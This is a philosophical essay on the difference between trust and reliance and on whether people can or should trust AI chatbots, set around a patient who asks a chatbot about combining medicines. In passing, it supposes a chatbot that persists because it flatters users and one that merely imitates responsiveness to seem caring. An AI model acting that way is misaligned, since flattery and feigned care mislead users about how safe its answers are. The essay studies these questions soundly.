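# Whether people should trust AI, and whether they can interact with it without trust

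## What trust is and how it differs from reliance

Trust is an attitude people take toward those they depend on. A person who trusts lets someone else be in a position to harm something that matters to her, such as her health or a secret, and expects that no harm will come. Philosophers have mostly studied trust between people, and they began late. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier found a "strange silence" about it in moral philosophy. Since then, software that answers questions in ordinary language has led people to ask whether they can take the same attitude toward a machine, and whether they should.

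A patient who already takes one medicine wants to add another. She asks a chatbot whether she can take the two together. It answers that she can, and she swallows the second pill.

Some people would say that if she trusted the chatbot, she made a mistake, because trusting an AI system is intrinsically bad, whatever the consequences. They think she may at most rely on it, and should keep checking what it tells her. Others would say that she could not avoid trusting it. They think an interaction without trust is not meaningful, so anyone who wants to interact with an AI system, rather than just operate it, has to trust it.

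Whether the two claims contradict each other, as they seem to, depends on what "trust" means. The story leaves that open because it doesn't describe what went on in the patient's mind between reading the answer and swallowing the pill.

### Reliance and the betrayal test

Reliance is a weaker notion than trust and easier to define. Richard Holton, whose 1994 paper shaped much of the later debate, held that to rely on something happening is to plan on it happening, or to "work around the supposition that it will" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*). This requires little in the way of belief or feeling. People rely on chairs and on the weather, and they can rely on something while doubting that it will do what they need. The patient relied on the chatbot's answer when she swallowed the pill, whether she felt sure or worried.

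Most philosophers treat trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", as Katherine Hawley put it. This view is puzzling whatever the factor is, because, as *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out, reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. A patient in bad pain at three in the morning, when the pharmacies are closed, has an excellent reason to rely on whatever source she can reach, but her situation gives her no reason to trust it.

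Most of the later literature distinguishes trust from mere reliance using a test from Baier, which is whether a failure would make it reasonable to feel betrayed and not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours used him as a clock because his habits were so regular. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives a similar example, in which a teacher knows it is time for class when a colleague passes the door just before noon each day. If the colleague doesn't pass one day, the teacher has no reason to reproach her, but would have one if she had promised to knock and forgot. According to Cogley, betrayal differs from mere disappointment because it involves feeling that someone has ruptured or violated an important relationship.

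The betrayal test has exceptions in both directions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse, in the hope that the gesture will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it is hard to see how a failure the parents saw coming could betray them. Hawley observes that Judas betrayed Jesus even though Jesus knew what Judas would do and so can hardly have trusted him. Betrayal is therefore better treated as a symptom of trust than as its definition. The test also doesn't explain why feeling betrayed is ever a fitting response. Proposals about what trust adds to reliance try to explain this.

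### What reliance lacks

Baier distinguished trust from reliance by appealing to goodwill. Suppose someone has poisoned food at the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, relying on new security guards to deter the next poisoner. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier wrote. The customers have lost confidence that the people around them mean them no harm, and for Baier trust is that confidence. People who trust accept that others could bear them ill will but do not expect it. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, without expecting goodwill. One possible reply is that professionalism is goodwill in a broad sense. Karen Jones, who once defended a goodwill account herself, came to reject this reply because it makes goodwill a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive.

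Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest, where Baier had based it on goodwill. On his "encapsulated interest" account, a trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue, so she has her own reason to look after the other party's interests and counts them among hers. This explains trust between near-strangers fairly well, since they often know little about each other beyond what each stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around, since he likes to daydream about having sex with them. He serves enough of their interests to meet Hardin's definition, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why they had their jobs. He is reliable, and Hardin's account seems to capture only reliability.

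Holton thinks that what trust adds to reliance is an attitude of the person who trusts, which he calls the participant stance. She treats the other person as responsible for what he does, and so is ready to feel betrayed if he lets her down. Holton imagines a climber who can grab either her partner's hand or the rope and thinks them equally reliable. If she takes the hand, she trusts her partner and their relationship moves forward a little, which wouldn't happen if she took the rope. Hawley objects that her partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night, and treat her throughout as a responsible person, though she never agreed to do it and would hate for him to make it a matter of trust. If she didn't cook one evening, he would be wrong to feel betrayed, even though the case meets every condition in Holton's account.

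Hawley thinks the dinner case lacks a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her example of someone who habitually brings too much lunch to work and a colleague who eats the leftovers. The colleague merely relies on the leftovers. If the two start planning their lunches together, failing to bring extra food calls for an apology. For Hawley, to trust someone is to believe they have a commitment to do something and to rely on them to meet it. The commitment can be implicit or come with a job, and their motive for keeping it does not matter.

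Andrew Kirton answers Hawley with the story of a sunken navy ship. The officers sat fairly safely in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The rescuers had a duty to save the officers first. One of the enlisted men trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. If his reaction was fitting, people sometimes trust others to act against their commitments. A defender of Hawley could look for a deeper commitment that the rescuers broke, perhaps one to anyone drowning. But she would then have to say which commitments count, and the notion of commitment is already very broad.

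Jones, in her later work, and Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit base their accounts of trust on how people respond to being depended on. A trustworthy person finds the fact that someone is counting on her a compelling reason to come through. She may act from love, duty or conscientiousness, but not from indifference or ill will, because a person who felt either would not see the dependence as a reason. Whoever trusts her expects this response. The difficulty is that she can respond only to dependence she knows about. A parent may trust her daughter's friend to keep a promise to bring the daughter home from a party without the friend knowing that the parent is counting on it. Baier explicitly allowed for trust of which the trusted person is unaware, and such trust seems common in ordinary life.

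Philosophers have not settled on one of these accounts, and some have concluded that there are several kinds of trust and no single factor that distinguishes trust from reliance. But in every account, the person who trusts expects something that only an agent can provide, and this matters more for the patient and her chatbot than the differences between the accounts. A rope cannot meet such an expectation because it has no goodwill, has made no commitments and does not notice who is hanging from it. Agent-directed trust here means reliance plus an expectation of this kind. Jones concluded in 1996, "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." The words "or artificial" allow for trust in some machines, but whether a chatbot is the right kind of agent is a separate question.

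People also use "trust" in a weaker sense, to mean relying on something and believing it will perform. Paul Faulkner calls this "predictive" trust and distinguishes it from "affective" trust, which includes the thought that the other party ought to come through. He notes that predictive trust cannot be betrayed. When people talk about trusting software, they probably often mean only predictive trust. In this report's terms that is confident reliance, and someone who objects to trusting AI need not object to it.

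### Why checking displaces trust

Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if the roots were healthy. Suppose someone trusts a friend to drive straight home after work, but then secretly follows his car the whole way. It is odd to say that she is trusting him as she follows.

The explanation is that trust involves vulnerability. Someone who trusts accepts that the other party could fail them, and leaves that party some discretion about how to do the job. Baier's babysitter exceeds her discretion when she decides to paint the nursery purple. Parents who watch a babysitter on camera all evening leave her hardly any discretion. As they watch more, they gradually depend less on her and more on their own ability to notice if she does something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that beyond some threshold more monitoring means less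 trust, and a passing glance at the camera surely doesn't reduce trust. Nobody seems to have said where the threshold lies, and Faulkner's phrase "too much reflection" leaves the question open.

Some precautions are compatible with trust. A parent who lends a teenager the car may buy extra insurance first and still trust the teenager to drive it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as monitoring in a loose sense that is compatible with trust. This seems to be because the insurance reduces the consequences of a crash but doesn't let the parent check how the teenager is driving.

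On that distinction, checking an AI's output means taking any step to find out whether it is right before acting on it. If the patient reads the leaflet in the packet before she takes the pill, she has checked. If she only keeps a pharmacist's number by the phone in case she feels ill afterwards, she has not checked, and she may trust the chatbot completely. The advice to rely on AI and keep checking is advice against trust only because checking and trust each limit the other. If they didn't, a person could follow the advice without trusting AI any less.

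### Trusting a rope, and the ground

Nguyen thinks climbers mean it literally when they speak of trusting the rope. A novice halfway up a wall may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, and she is relying on hers to save her life. Yet she tests it gingerly and keeps telling herself to trust it, which is a sign that she does not yet. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has beginners climb slightly above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until falling bores them, then climb a little higher and do it again. An experienced climber trained this way gives the rope no thought, so her attention is free for the climb. The novice and the experienced climber rely on the rope equally, but the experienced one also trusts it, in that she has stopped asking whether it will hold.

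Nguyen calls this the unquestioning attitude, referred to here as unquestioning trust. It is reliance on something together with a settled disposition not to question whether it will perform. On his account, a person who trusts in this way is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job, and also to deflect questions about that acceptance. He took this two-layer structure from Holton's work on willpower, in which a resolution is an intention to do something together with a second intention to protect the first. People with limited time and attention cannot reopen every decision each time a consideration comes up. Resolutions let them treat some of their own plans as settled, and trust lets them do the same with things outside themselves.

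Trust in this sense need not be blind. Someone can come to trust after a long investigation, since the account describes the state a person ends up in, not how she got there. Strong enough evidence will still reopen the question, but it takes more evidence than it would without trust. A person may catch a film-loving friend in a mistake about one cast list and go on taking his word about films. Trust is also compatible with general doubts. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who lectures on how unreliable memory is, including her own, but still trusts her memory of when her doctor's appointment is and acts on it without hesitation. By the same reasoning, a patient could openly agree that chatbots make things up and still trust the one she uses each time she asks it something.

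Nguyen's most striking example is the ground, which people usually walk on without thinking about it. After an earthquake, they rely on it just as much as before because they have nowhere else to stand, but they can no longer take it for granted. Betty Berzon, who lived through a magnitude 6.6 earthquake, wrote that "being betrayed by the ground underneath you" felt like "the ultimate treachery", and that she needed weeks to recover her balance.

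Nguyen takes this language literally, and he adds that even if it is a metaphor, as a sceptic would say, we still need to explain why frightened people keep using it. His better evidence comes from experience rather than language. Another driver once lost control on a country road and hit his car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as ever, and if asked he would have rated their goodwill and responsiveness just as he had before, but he could no longer drive without suspicion. He had lost something distinct from both reliance and his opinion of other people's motives. If his account of himself is accurate, theories of agent-directed trust miss something even when the trusted parties are agents.

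Nguyen still has to explain why the failure of an object should feel like more than a disappointment. He points out that people feel betrayed by a shaking hand or a failing memory, even though no promise has been broken, because a part of themselves has stopped working as it should. On his account, trusting something outside the body means treating it in the same way, by letting it guide thought and action without checking it. A driver whose steering fails therefore reacts more sharply than someone whose bookshelf collapses, because the steering had become nearly a part of her. Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list in an online document, and whichever of them is in the shop buys whatever is on it. He treats the list much as he would his own memory, so, as he notes, the company that runs the software could add an item and he would buy it.

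The account explains some cases that are difficult for older theories. An employee may be furious when payroll staff break their commitments, but it would be strange to say they betrayed her, because they were never close enough to her own functioning. Farmers depend on the weather but do not feel betrayed by a drought. Nguyen suggests that weather and garden flowers are too plainly independent of people for anyone to try to absorb them, whereas a smartphone seems built to do what its owner wants. A chatbot does not fit neatly into either group, because it does what the user asks and also answers back.

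Two doubts about Nguyen's account remain. The first comes from Sanford Goldberg's view of designed objects, which implies that anger at a broken phone is really aimed at the people who made it. That may be right for phones, but it cannot explain every case. A climber who wants to know whether an old rope is still sound after years of falls is not concerned with the manufacturer's intentions. The second doubt is about the betrayal test. Nguyen says he accepts it, but the betrayal he finds in objects is a kind of alienation, which he describes as a type "or at least close neighbor" of betrayal. Someone who holds Baier's test strictly can reply that the attitude he has found is real but passes only because he loosened the test. The disagreement is partly about the word "trust". Nguyen wants to add a second form of trust to the agent-directed accounts, not replace them, and he says he cares more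 about the attitude than its name. It seems well established that people do stop questioning the things they use, and that this differs from merely using them.

### Trustworthiness and distrust

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust, and either can exist without the other. The patient may trust a chatbot that invents drug interactions, and users may not trust a chatbot that almost never errs. Her trust may be reasonable even though it is misplaced, if all her evidence favoured the chatbot. What it takes to deserve trust depends on the form of trust. Agent-directed trust requires the trusted party to be competent and willing to do the job, and on many theories willing for the right sort of reason. To deserve the trust we place in an object such as a rope, the object needs only to be sound. Trust and trustworthiness also depend on the task. A person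 can trust a neighbour to water the plants without trusting him to look after her daughter, and a chatbot that deserves trust about grammar may deserve none about medicines.

Distrust is more than the absence of trust. If the patient never asks a chatbot about medicines because she can ask her sister, a pharmacist, she neither trusts nor distrusts it. Distrust is a wary expectation that someone or something will fail to do what it should. A colleague may well be hurt if nobody asks her for help because they think she will botch the work, but she has no complaint if they do not ask because she is busy. Hawley defines distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Jason D'Cruz offers a counterexample. A financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He believes they are committed to repaying and does not rely on them to do it, but he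 is placing a bet, and it sounds wrong to say that he distrusts them.

Nguyen's version is simpler and also covers objects. To distrust something is to actively question it. A person can also be neutral, with no inclination either to question the thing or to leave it unquestioned. Nguyen trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground, and is neutral about an ordinary hiking path, where he responds to bumps as they come. People sometimes rely on things they distrust. A runner on a bad trail may have to put her weight on ground she distrusts, so she goes slowly and watches her feet. A patient with nobody else to ask could likewise rely on a chatbot while questioning what it tells him.

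Someone who accepts that people should not trust AI does not have to be suspicious of everything a chatbot produces. She could instead be neutral, and question an answer when something about it looks odd. That may not be enough checking, since a wrong answer about two medicines may not look odd.

### Which trust the two claims are about

If trust means agent-directed trust, the first claim is that the patient should not expect goodwill, commitment or responsiveness from a chatbot. She could follow this advice and still take every pill the chatbot approved without question. If trust means unquestioning trust, the claim is that she should keep checking whether each answer is right, whatever she believes about the chatbot's nature. The two readings also need different arguments for calling the trust bad in itself. Expecting goodwill from something that has none looks like a mistake even when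 no harm follows. But the obvious problem with not questioning a source is that errors get through, which is an effect of the trust rather than a fault in the trust itself.

The meaning of the second claim also depends on the kind of trust involved. If it is agent-directed trust, the claim means that an exchange is meaningless unless the patient treats the chatbot as someone who can let her down. If it is unquestioning trust, she cannot get anywhere in an exchange while questioning every sentence. A person might find one version plausible and the other absurd.

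So the claims contradict each other only if "trust" means the same thing in both. It could be wrong to expect goodwill from a chatbot and also impossible to use one without leaving some of its answers unquestioned. A patient who took the pill without questioning the chatbot's answer, and without imagining that anyone had cared for her, would be acting consistently with both claims. Conversely, she might believe that the chatbot wishes her well and still check its advice against the leaflet, as people do when kind relatives give medical advice.

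## Whether an AI system can be trusted at all

Some philosophers would say that the patient relied on her chatbot but did not trust it, even if she believed that it wished her well. They think a chatbot is the wrong kind of thing for anyone to trust. In their view, talk of trusting one is a category mistake, which means describing something in terms that fit nothing of its kind, such as asking how much Tuesday weighs.

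The argument's two premises are that people can trust only what has motives, makes commitments or bears responsibility for its actions, and that no AI system does any of this. If both are true, people can rely on AI systems but never trust them, and it makes no sense to call such a system trustworthy. The argument applies to agent-directed trust, not to the unquestioning trust that a climber can have in a rope.

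In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the companies behind it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. On his view, a chatbot that makes up drug interactions is unreliable, but it isn't untrustworthy in the way a swindler is.

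### The case for a category mistake

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches Metzinger's conclusion by examining the main theories of trust. As he reads them, they all require that the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet these conditions. Affective theories, such as Baier's, also require the other party to act from goodwill. Normative theories require it to act on a commitment and be able to take the blame for breaking it. Ryan thinks AI systems fail both tests because they feel nothing, so they cannot care that somebody is counting on them, and because they cannot bear moral responsibility.

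The remaining theories are rational theories, which define trust as a prediction, made after weighing the odds, that someone will do what we count on them to do. An AI system can easily be trusted in this sense, so Ryan has to show that rational theories describe only reliance. He uses Nancy Potter's version of the sexist employer example, in which the employer treats his female employees decently because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, so a rational theory implies that they can trust him. But if they know why he behaves well, he can only disappoint them, not betray them.

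A defender of rational theories could reply that a good prediction depends on more than the employer's record. The women would also want to know what he would do if nobody enforced the law, and the answer is alarming. Their reluctance to call him trustworthy may reflect that prediction rather than his motives as such. The point about betrayal is harder to answer, because a mistaken prediction doesn't wrong anybody. Still, the employer has bad motives, and his case is good evidence that motives matter in those who have them. It doesn't settle what to say about a program that detects tumours, which has no contempt for its patients.

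*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it. Hatherley illustrates the distinction with two examples. Stan, a burglar, knows that Jane is out of her house from nine to seven every Monday, and relies on her to stay away while he robs it. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, relies on the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. Only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley explains the difference partly by motives, and cites Hardin, who said he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it were programmed to serve his interests. Hatherley also argues that trust creates obligations. A doctor who knows that a patient trusts her owes him a real attempt to treat him, and he may blame her if she doesn't make one. If an AI system misses a disease and the patient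 dies, people look for someone else to blame, such as the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.

Jane, however, is a person with motives and responsibilities. Stan, the burglar, doesn't trust her because she doesn't know he is relying on her and never committed to being out. The example therefore shows that trust requires more than reliance, but not that only an agent could supply what is missing. The comparison with the sun also overlooks that a diagnostic system, unlike the sun, has a job, and fails at it when it misses a tumour.

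Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, bases his version of the argument on what trust is for, rather than on intuitions about burglars and sunrises. Following Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, he says that trust helps people cope with needing one another. When someone asks a friend to keep a secret, the friend has an extra reason to keep it because he knows she is counting on him, so her trust makes her a little safer. In his summary of the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, he points out that nothing similar happens with machines. Expecting a car not to break down doesn't make a breakdown less likely, and YouTube's algorithm doesn't recommend better videos to viewers who trust it.

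This lets him answer the objection that we trust plenty of things that aren't human. A dog can respond to its owner's trust, and a hospital can respond through the people who work there. He accepts that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if it delivered perfect care. That is hard to accept, and Hawley, for whom motives are irrelevant, could call the hospital trustworthy as long as it kept its commitments. But responsiveness has an advantage over goodwill as a condition on trust, because it has consequences one can look for.

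### Whether only agents can deserve trust

*Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* is a short reply to Simion and Kelp's account, which holds that something can be trustworthy without having a mind. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and they think a machine can have obligations because it has a function. They model this on the heart. Nobody designed hearts, but they have the function of pumping blood because doing so kept our ancestors alive and so helps explain why hearts exist today. A heart that beats irregularly is therefore not working as it should. Philosophers call a function with this sort of history etiological.

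A machine also has a design function, which comes from what its makers intended. This usually agrees with the function it gets from its history. But suppose somebody programs a cancer detector to crash whenever it meets an ordinary tumour. It works as designed, yet nobody would call it trustworthy. Simion and Kelp's explanation is that history overrides design when the two conflict. People keep making cancer detectors because earlier ones found tumours, so this one is obliged to find them whatever its designer intended. Their account also gives a reason for the long lists of virtues in official guidelines, which otherwise look arbitrary. A loan-scoring system ought to be explainable, since rejected applicants need to know what to change. A cancer detector may owe patients less explanation, because most of them couldn't follow it.

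*Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* argues that Simion and Kelp's account works well for diagnostic systems, whose function is to represent how things are, but is hard to extend to systems with other functions without making too many of them untrustworthy. Chatbots raise a further problem because people have kept using them for facts, company and help with homework, and it is hard to say which of these uses gives a chatbot its obligations. If a chatbot survived partly because it flatters users, Simion and Kelp need some reason not to count flattery among its functions. They can say that only real benefits count, but then somebody has to decide what benefits users, and the chatbot's history is no longer enough to determine its functions.

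A critic like Ryan will also doubt that these are obligations in the sense that matters for trust. A heart that stops has failed to do what hearts are supposed to do, but it hasn't wronged anyone. Simion and Kelp seem to have captured something people mean when they call a machine trustworthy, but it is closer to reliability in fulfilling a purpose than to the kind of trust that Baier says can be betrayed.

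Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the defences of trust in AI and describe two more that do not require the machine to have a mind. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a doctor who at first checks a system's treatment recommendations and keeps revising her opinion of it. Once she has seen enough to rely on it without monitoring it, she has what they call simple trust. Durán and Pozzi object that people often rely on things without monitoring them, so it is unclear why ceasing to monitor should turn reliance into trust. Nguyen's answer is that someone who trusts also resists reopening the question, unlike someone who has merely stopped paying attention.

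Nickel's account is closer to Hatherley's picture of medicine. He thinks a doctor trusts a system when she gives it some of her discretion and expects it to work as it should. She expects this of the system, but the people who built it have the duty to meet that expectation. This explains why relying on a diagnostic program differs from relying on the sun, even though the program has no duties. Durán and Pozzi wonder whether the doctor then trusts the system at all or only its makers. Sutrop, another philosopher in their survey, says the doctor trusts only the makers.

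Those who want to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" could also give up the assumption that trust in machines must resemble trust in people. There would then be two notions of trust. Both require reliability and something more, and both reassure people who are at risk and can't be sure what the other party will do. A trustworthy person must also have goodwill or a sense of obligation, while a trustworthy AI system must treat people fairly, leave them in control of their own decisions and allow humans to inspect and oversee it. For example, some programs that detect skin cancer have worked significantly worse on dark skin. A hospital that looked only at a program's average accuracy could miss this, but under the second notion of trust it would also have to check whether the program treats patients fairly.

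The charge of nonsense fails against this proposal because its supporters don't claim that the program has a will. But they do accept the critics' main point, that the trust people place in one another doesn't extend to machines. The remaining disagreement is over whether to use the word "trust". A critic could say that "accurate for all patients, fair and open to inspection" describes the good program well enough, and is less likely to make people think the program cares about them.

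The critics' vocabulary is less adequate when a system is bad, though. If trusting a chatbot is a category mistake, then distrusting one must be too, and people can only decline to rely on it. That leaves no word for the attitude of a patient who relies on the chatbot warily because she has nobody else to ask. This gap matters most with technology that is hard to understand and comes from large companies whose aims may differ from those of their users. Suspicion and even resentment may serve those users well, whether or not a machine is a fitting target for such feelings, and designers who learn that people distrust their product have a reason to change it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) proposes accommodating such an attitude in AI research, where people commonly assume that a system deserves trust if tests certify that it reliably does what its makers designed it for.

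This argument is about which concept would be more useful, and it depends on a guess about how people would use it. If people get used to talking about trusting machines, they may come to expect goodwill from them, as they do from people they trust, and become easier to mislead. Being able to voice distrust may be worth that risk, but the critics may not need to take it, because distrust in Nguyen's sense, which is active questioning, can be directed at anything. Ryan could agree that the wary patient distrusts the chatbot in that sense and still deny that she could ever have given it agent-directed trust. Trust and distrust would then no longer apply to the same things, which would make his account somewhat less neat but would not undermine his argument.

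### Whether chatbots respond to trust

Even if only an agent can deserve this kind of trust, AI systems might turn out to be agents of the right kind. Ryan and Pepijn Al both limit their claims to narrow AI, by which Ryan means systems for specific or limited tasks. That suited their examples, which included fraud detectors and route planners. But the patient's chatbot can discuss her medicines, draft a complaint to her landlord and write a small computer program. Some newer systems are also agents in the software sense, meaning they carry out a task in many steps and operate other programs along the way. These systems don't fit Ryan's description of narrow AI, even if they lack the general, human-like abilities he contrasts with it. The critics therefore have to argue separately that such systems can't deserve this kind of trust.

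The patient might tell the chatbot that she is alone, is counting on it, and will take the pill if it says she can. Chatbots of this kind produce each answer from the text of the conversation, so her message can change the answer. It may be longer and more cautious, and may urge her to ring a pharmacist first. A car cannot respond to trust in this way. Since a chatbot can, Pepijn Al's remark that trusting AI systems does not change how they act is no longer quite true.

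Like a friend, the chatbot can't respond to trust that she doesn't express. One might object that it reacts to her words rather than her trust, since silent trust would have got her the ordinary answer, and someone who typed the same plea as a joke would have got the cautious one. But a good liar can also make a friend feel needed.

It seems better to ask how a chatbot's answers change when users tell it that they depend on it. On Pepijn Al's account, trust is useful because it makes the other party more likely to do what it is trusted to do. If the chatbot makes fewer mistakes after such a plea, it does for users at least part of what a trustworthy friend does. If its answers only become warmer, it is imitating responsiveness, which may leave a patient worse off because she feels safer than she is. Researchers could test this by putting the same medical questions to a chatbot with and without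 the plea and counting the errors.

Jones's account requires the other party to treat the dependence as a reason, so making fewer errors would not be enough to satisfy everyone. A thermostat reacts to the temperature without treating it as a reason, and a chatbot might react to pleas in the same way. If the chatbot wrote that it took the patient's trust seriously, that would be weak evidence, because a program that has learned from huge amounts of human writing could produce that sentence whether or not it treated her dependence as a reason. Stronger evidence would be that it gave weight to her dependence across many situations, including ones where she used no stock phrase and ones where something favored a different response, such as her obvious wish to hear that the pill was safe.

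Some of the philosophers in Durán and Pozzi's survey require much less of what we trust. Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal agency to AI systems, and support this with Bruno Latour's example of a Berlin key, which a person cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps keep residents in the habit of locking up, so in a weak sense it acts. If that is enough for agency, AI systems surely have it, but so does the climber's rope, and the critics never meant to deny agency of that kind. Chen asks for a disposition to prove reliable "under the trust of others". This sounds like Pepijn Al's condition but is weaker. A trustworthy friend is reliable partly because people trust him, but a bridge can meet Chen's condition just by being reliable while people trust it.

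Lewis and Marsh go furthest, judging agency by how a system functions and how others perceive it and reason about it. They consider it unjustified human exceptionalism to rule out agency in machines altogether. On their view, a chatbot that consistently behaved as though the patient's dependence were a reason to act might be fully responsive to that dependence. Ryan would answer that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. A test of behaviour will not resolve this central disagreement for someone who thinks trust requires a trustee who can care. But a hospital feels nothing either, so anyone who agrees with Ryan has to say that patients who trust a hospital are really trusting the people in it.

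Ryan also argues that machines cannot care because their emotional reactions are pre-defined and programmed. He discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light, although the passenger's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no alternative. This argument fits the robot better than a current chatbot, whose makers train it on examples and do not write its answers in advance. Ryan accepts that AI systems often act independently of their makers' intentions. So the fact that someone built chatbots adds little to the case against trusting them, which has to rest on their lack of feeling or responsibility.

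The critics' strongest argument concerns responsibility. Hawley's account requires a commitment, and a commitment has to bind someone later on. A chatbot may appear to make one when it writes that it will warn the patient whenever it is unsure, but a chatbot that keeps no record of the conversation cannot keep a promise to raise the matter again next week. An agent with stored memory and calendar access could, and its later actions might match what it wrote earlier quite dependably.

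Even then, it is unclear who has broken a commitment when they don't match. If the patient complains, the chatbot may apologise and change its next few answers, whereas Google Maps does neither when a driver blames it for a wrong turn. But the chatbot cannot compensate her, and there is no good reason to think that it loses anything by apologising. Durán and Pozzi raise a similar doubt about minimal agency in general, since it leaves open whether such systems could be responsible and accountable as humans are.

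Donati, in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, argues against dismissing all trust in autonomous agents as misplaced, but also against applying frameworks of "genuine" trust to them. Current chatbots do seem to fall somewhere in between. Unlike cars, they can react when a user says that she depends on them, but nobody can yet hold them to a commitment.

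### If trust in AI is impossible

Durán and Pozzi separate two claims that critics often make together, that trust in AI is impossible and that it is undesirable. Pepijn Al makes both claims when he writes that "we cannot and should not trust AI". If the first claim is literally true, nobody has ever trusted an AI system, so nobody's trust in one has ever been bad. It could still be bad for people to try to trust AI, or to think that they do.

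The critics don't seem to deny that people sometimes trust AI. Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that people can have "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social beings. Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced, but misplaced trust is still trust, as when someone trusts a swindler. Hatherley worries that medical AI will shift patients' trust from doctors to machines, which could hardly happen if patients couldn't trust machines.

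Suppose a patient thinks she is messaging a human pharmacist, but software is writing every reply. She expects goodwill and professional care, and would feel betrayed by a careless answer. It would be odd to say that she is only relying on the replies. She trusts the pharmacist, even though there isn't one. A user who knows she is talking to a chatbot, but can't help feeling that it cares about her, may be in nearly the same state.

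So the claim that AI cannot be trusted makes most sense if it means that an AI system cannot deserve agent-directed trust, even though people may give it. Someone who also thinks such trust is bad can accept that it occurs and explain what is wrong with trusting something that cannot deserve it. Or she can insist that real trust in AI never occurs and object only to people attempting it. Either way, she must explain why the mistake is bad, since some category mistakes, like the child's question about Tuesday, are harmless.

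## Whether trusting an AI is bad in itself

If a patient takes the wrong pill because they trusted a chatbot, that shows only that trusting an AI can have bad effects. Anyone who claims that such trust is bad in itself has to show that it would be bad even without bad effects.

### What "bad in itself" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces intrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it gives them pleasure. If someone then asks why pleasure is good, the only answer may be that it just is. The last thing in this chain has intrinsic value, and everything before it has extrinsic value, which it gets from something else. The most familiar kind of extrinsic value is instrumental value, the value of a means, such as the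 value money has because of what it buys.

Badness works the same way. If the patient's trust was bad because she might have poisoned herself, it was instrumentally bad, and the next question is why poisoning is bad. Those who think trust in AI is intrinsically bad must be willing to call it bad without appealing to anything else.

Christine Korsgaard pointed out that philosophers use "intrinsic value" both for the value something has for its own sake and for the value it has entirely because of its internal properties. Something can have the first kind of value without the second. Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake because of its history. Trust in AI, if it is bad, also depends on something beyond its internal properties. Nobody objects if the patient has the same confidence in her sister the pharmacist,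 so the fault would have to lie in a mismatch between the attitude and the chatbot. "Intrinsically bad" here means bad for its own sake, apart from any effects, and the trust could still be bad in that sense.

The claim can also be stronger or weaker. "Trusting AI is always bad" suggests that every case is bad on the whole, so people should never do it. "Trusting AI is bad in one respect" means only that every case has a flaw, which something else may outweigh. G. E. Moore thought that some very good things have an essential part that is bad. His example in *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), was compassion, which is admirable even though it has to include an awareness of someone's pain. Advice never to trust AI is justified only if the stronger claim is true, or at least if the flaw is too serious for ordinary benefits to outweigh.

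### Two patients and a flawless chatbot

Moore also proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. Nobody can imagine trust without someone who trusts, but comparing two lives that differ only in trust serves the same purpose.

Tess and Rhona have the same illness and use the same chatbot, which never makes a mistake. Over forty years they ask it the same questions about their medicines, get the same answers and follow every one without checking. They feel equally calm and stay equally well. The only difference is that Tess trusts the chatbot while Rhona merely relies on it. If trusting an AI is bad in itself, Tess's life must be worse than Rhona's in at least one respect.

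How Tess and Rhona differ depends on the kind of trust Tess has. If it is agent-directed trust, and Ryan is right that chatbots have no goodwill and make no commitments, then Tess expects something the chatbot doesn't have. She would feel betrayed if it failed her, but it never does. If it is unquestioning trust, Tess has settled that the answers are right and would brush off a passing doubt, while Rhona hasn't settled this and would start checking if an answer looked odd. No answer looks odd in forty years, so in this case the two women differ only in what they would do in situations that never arise.

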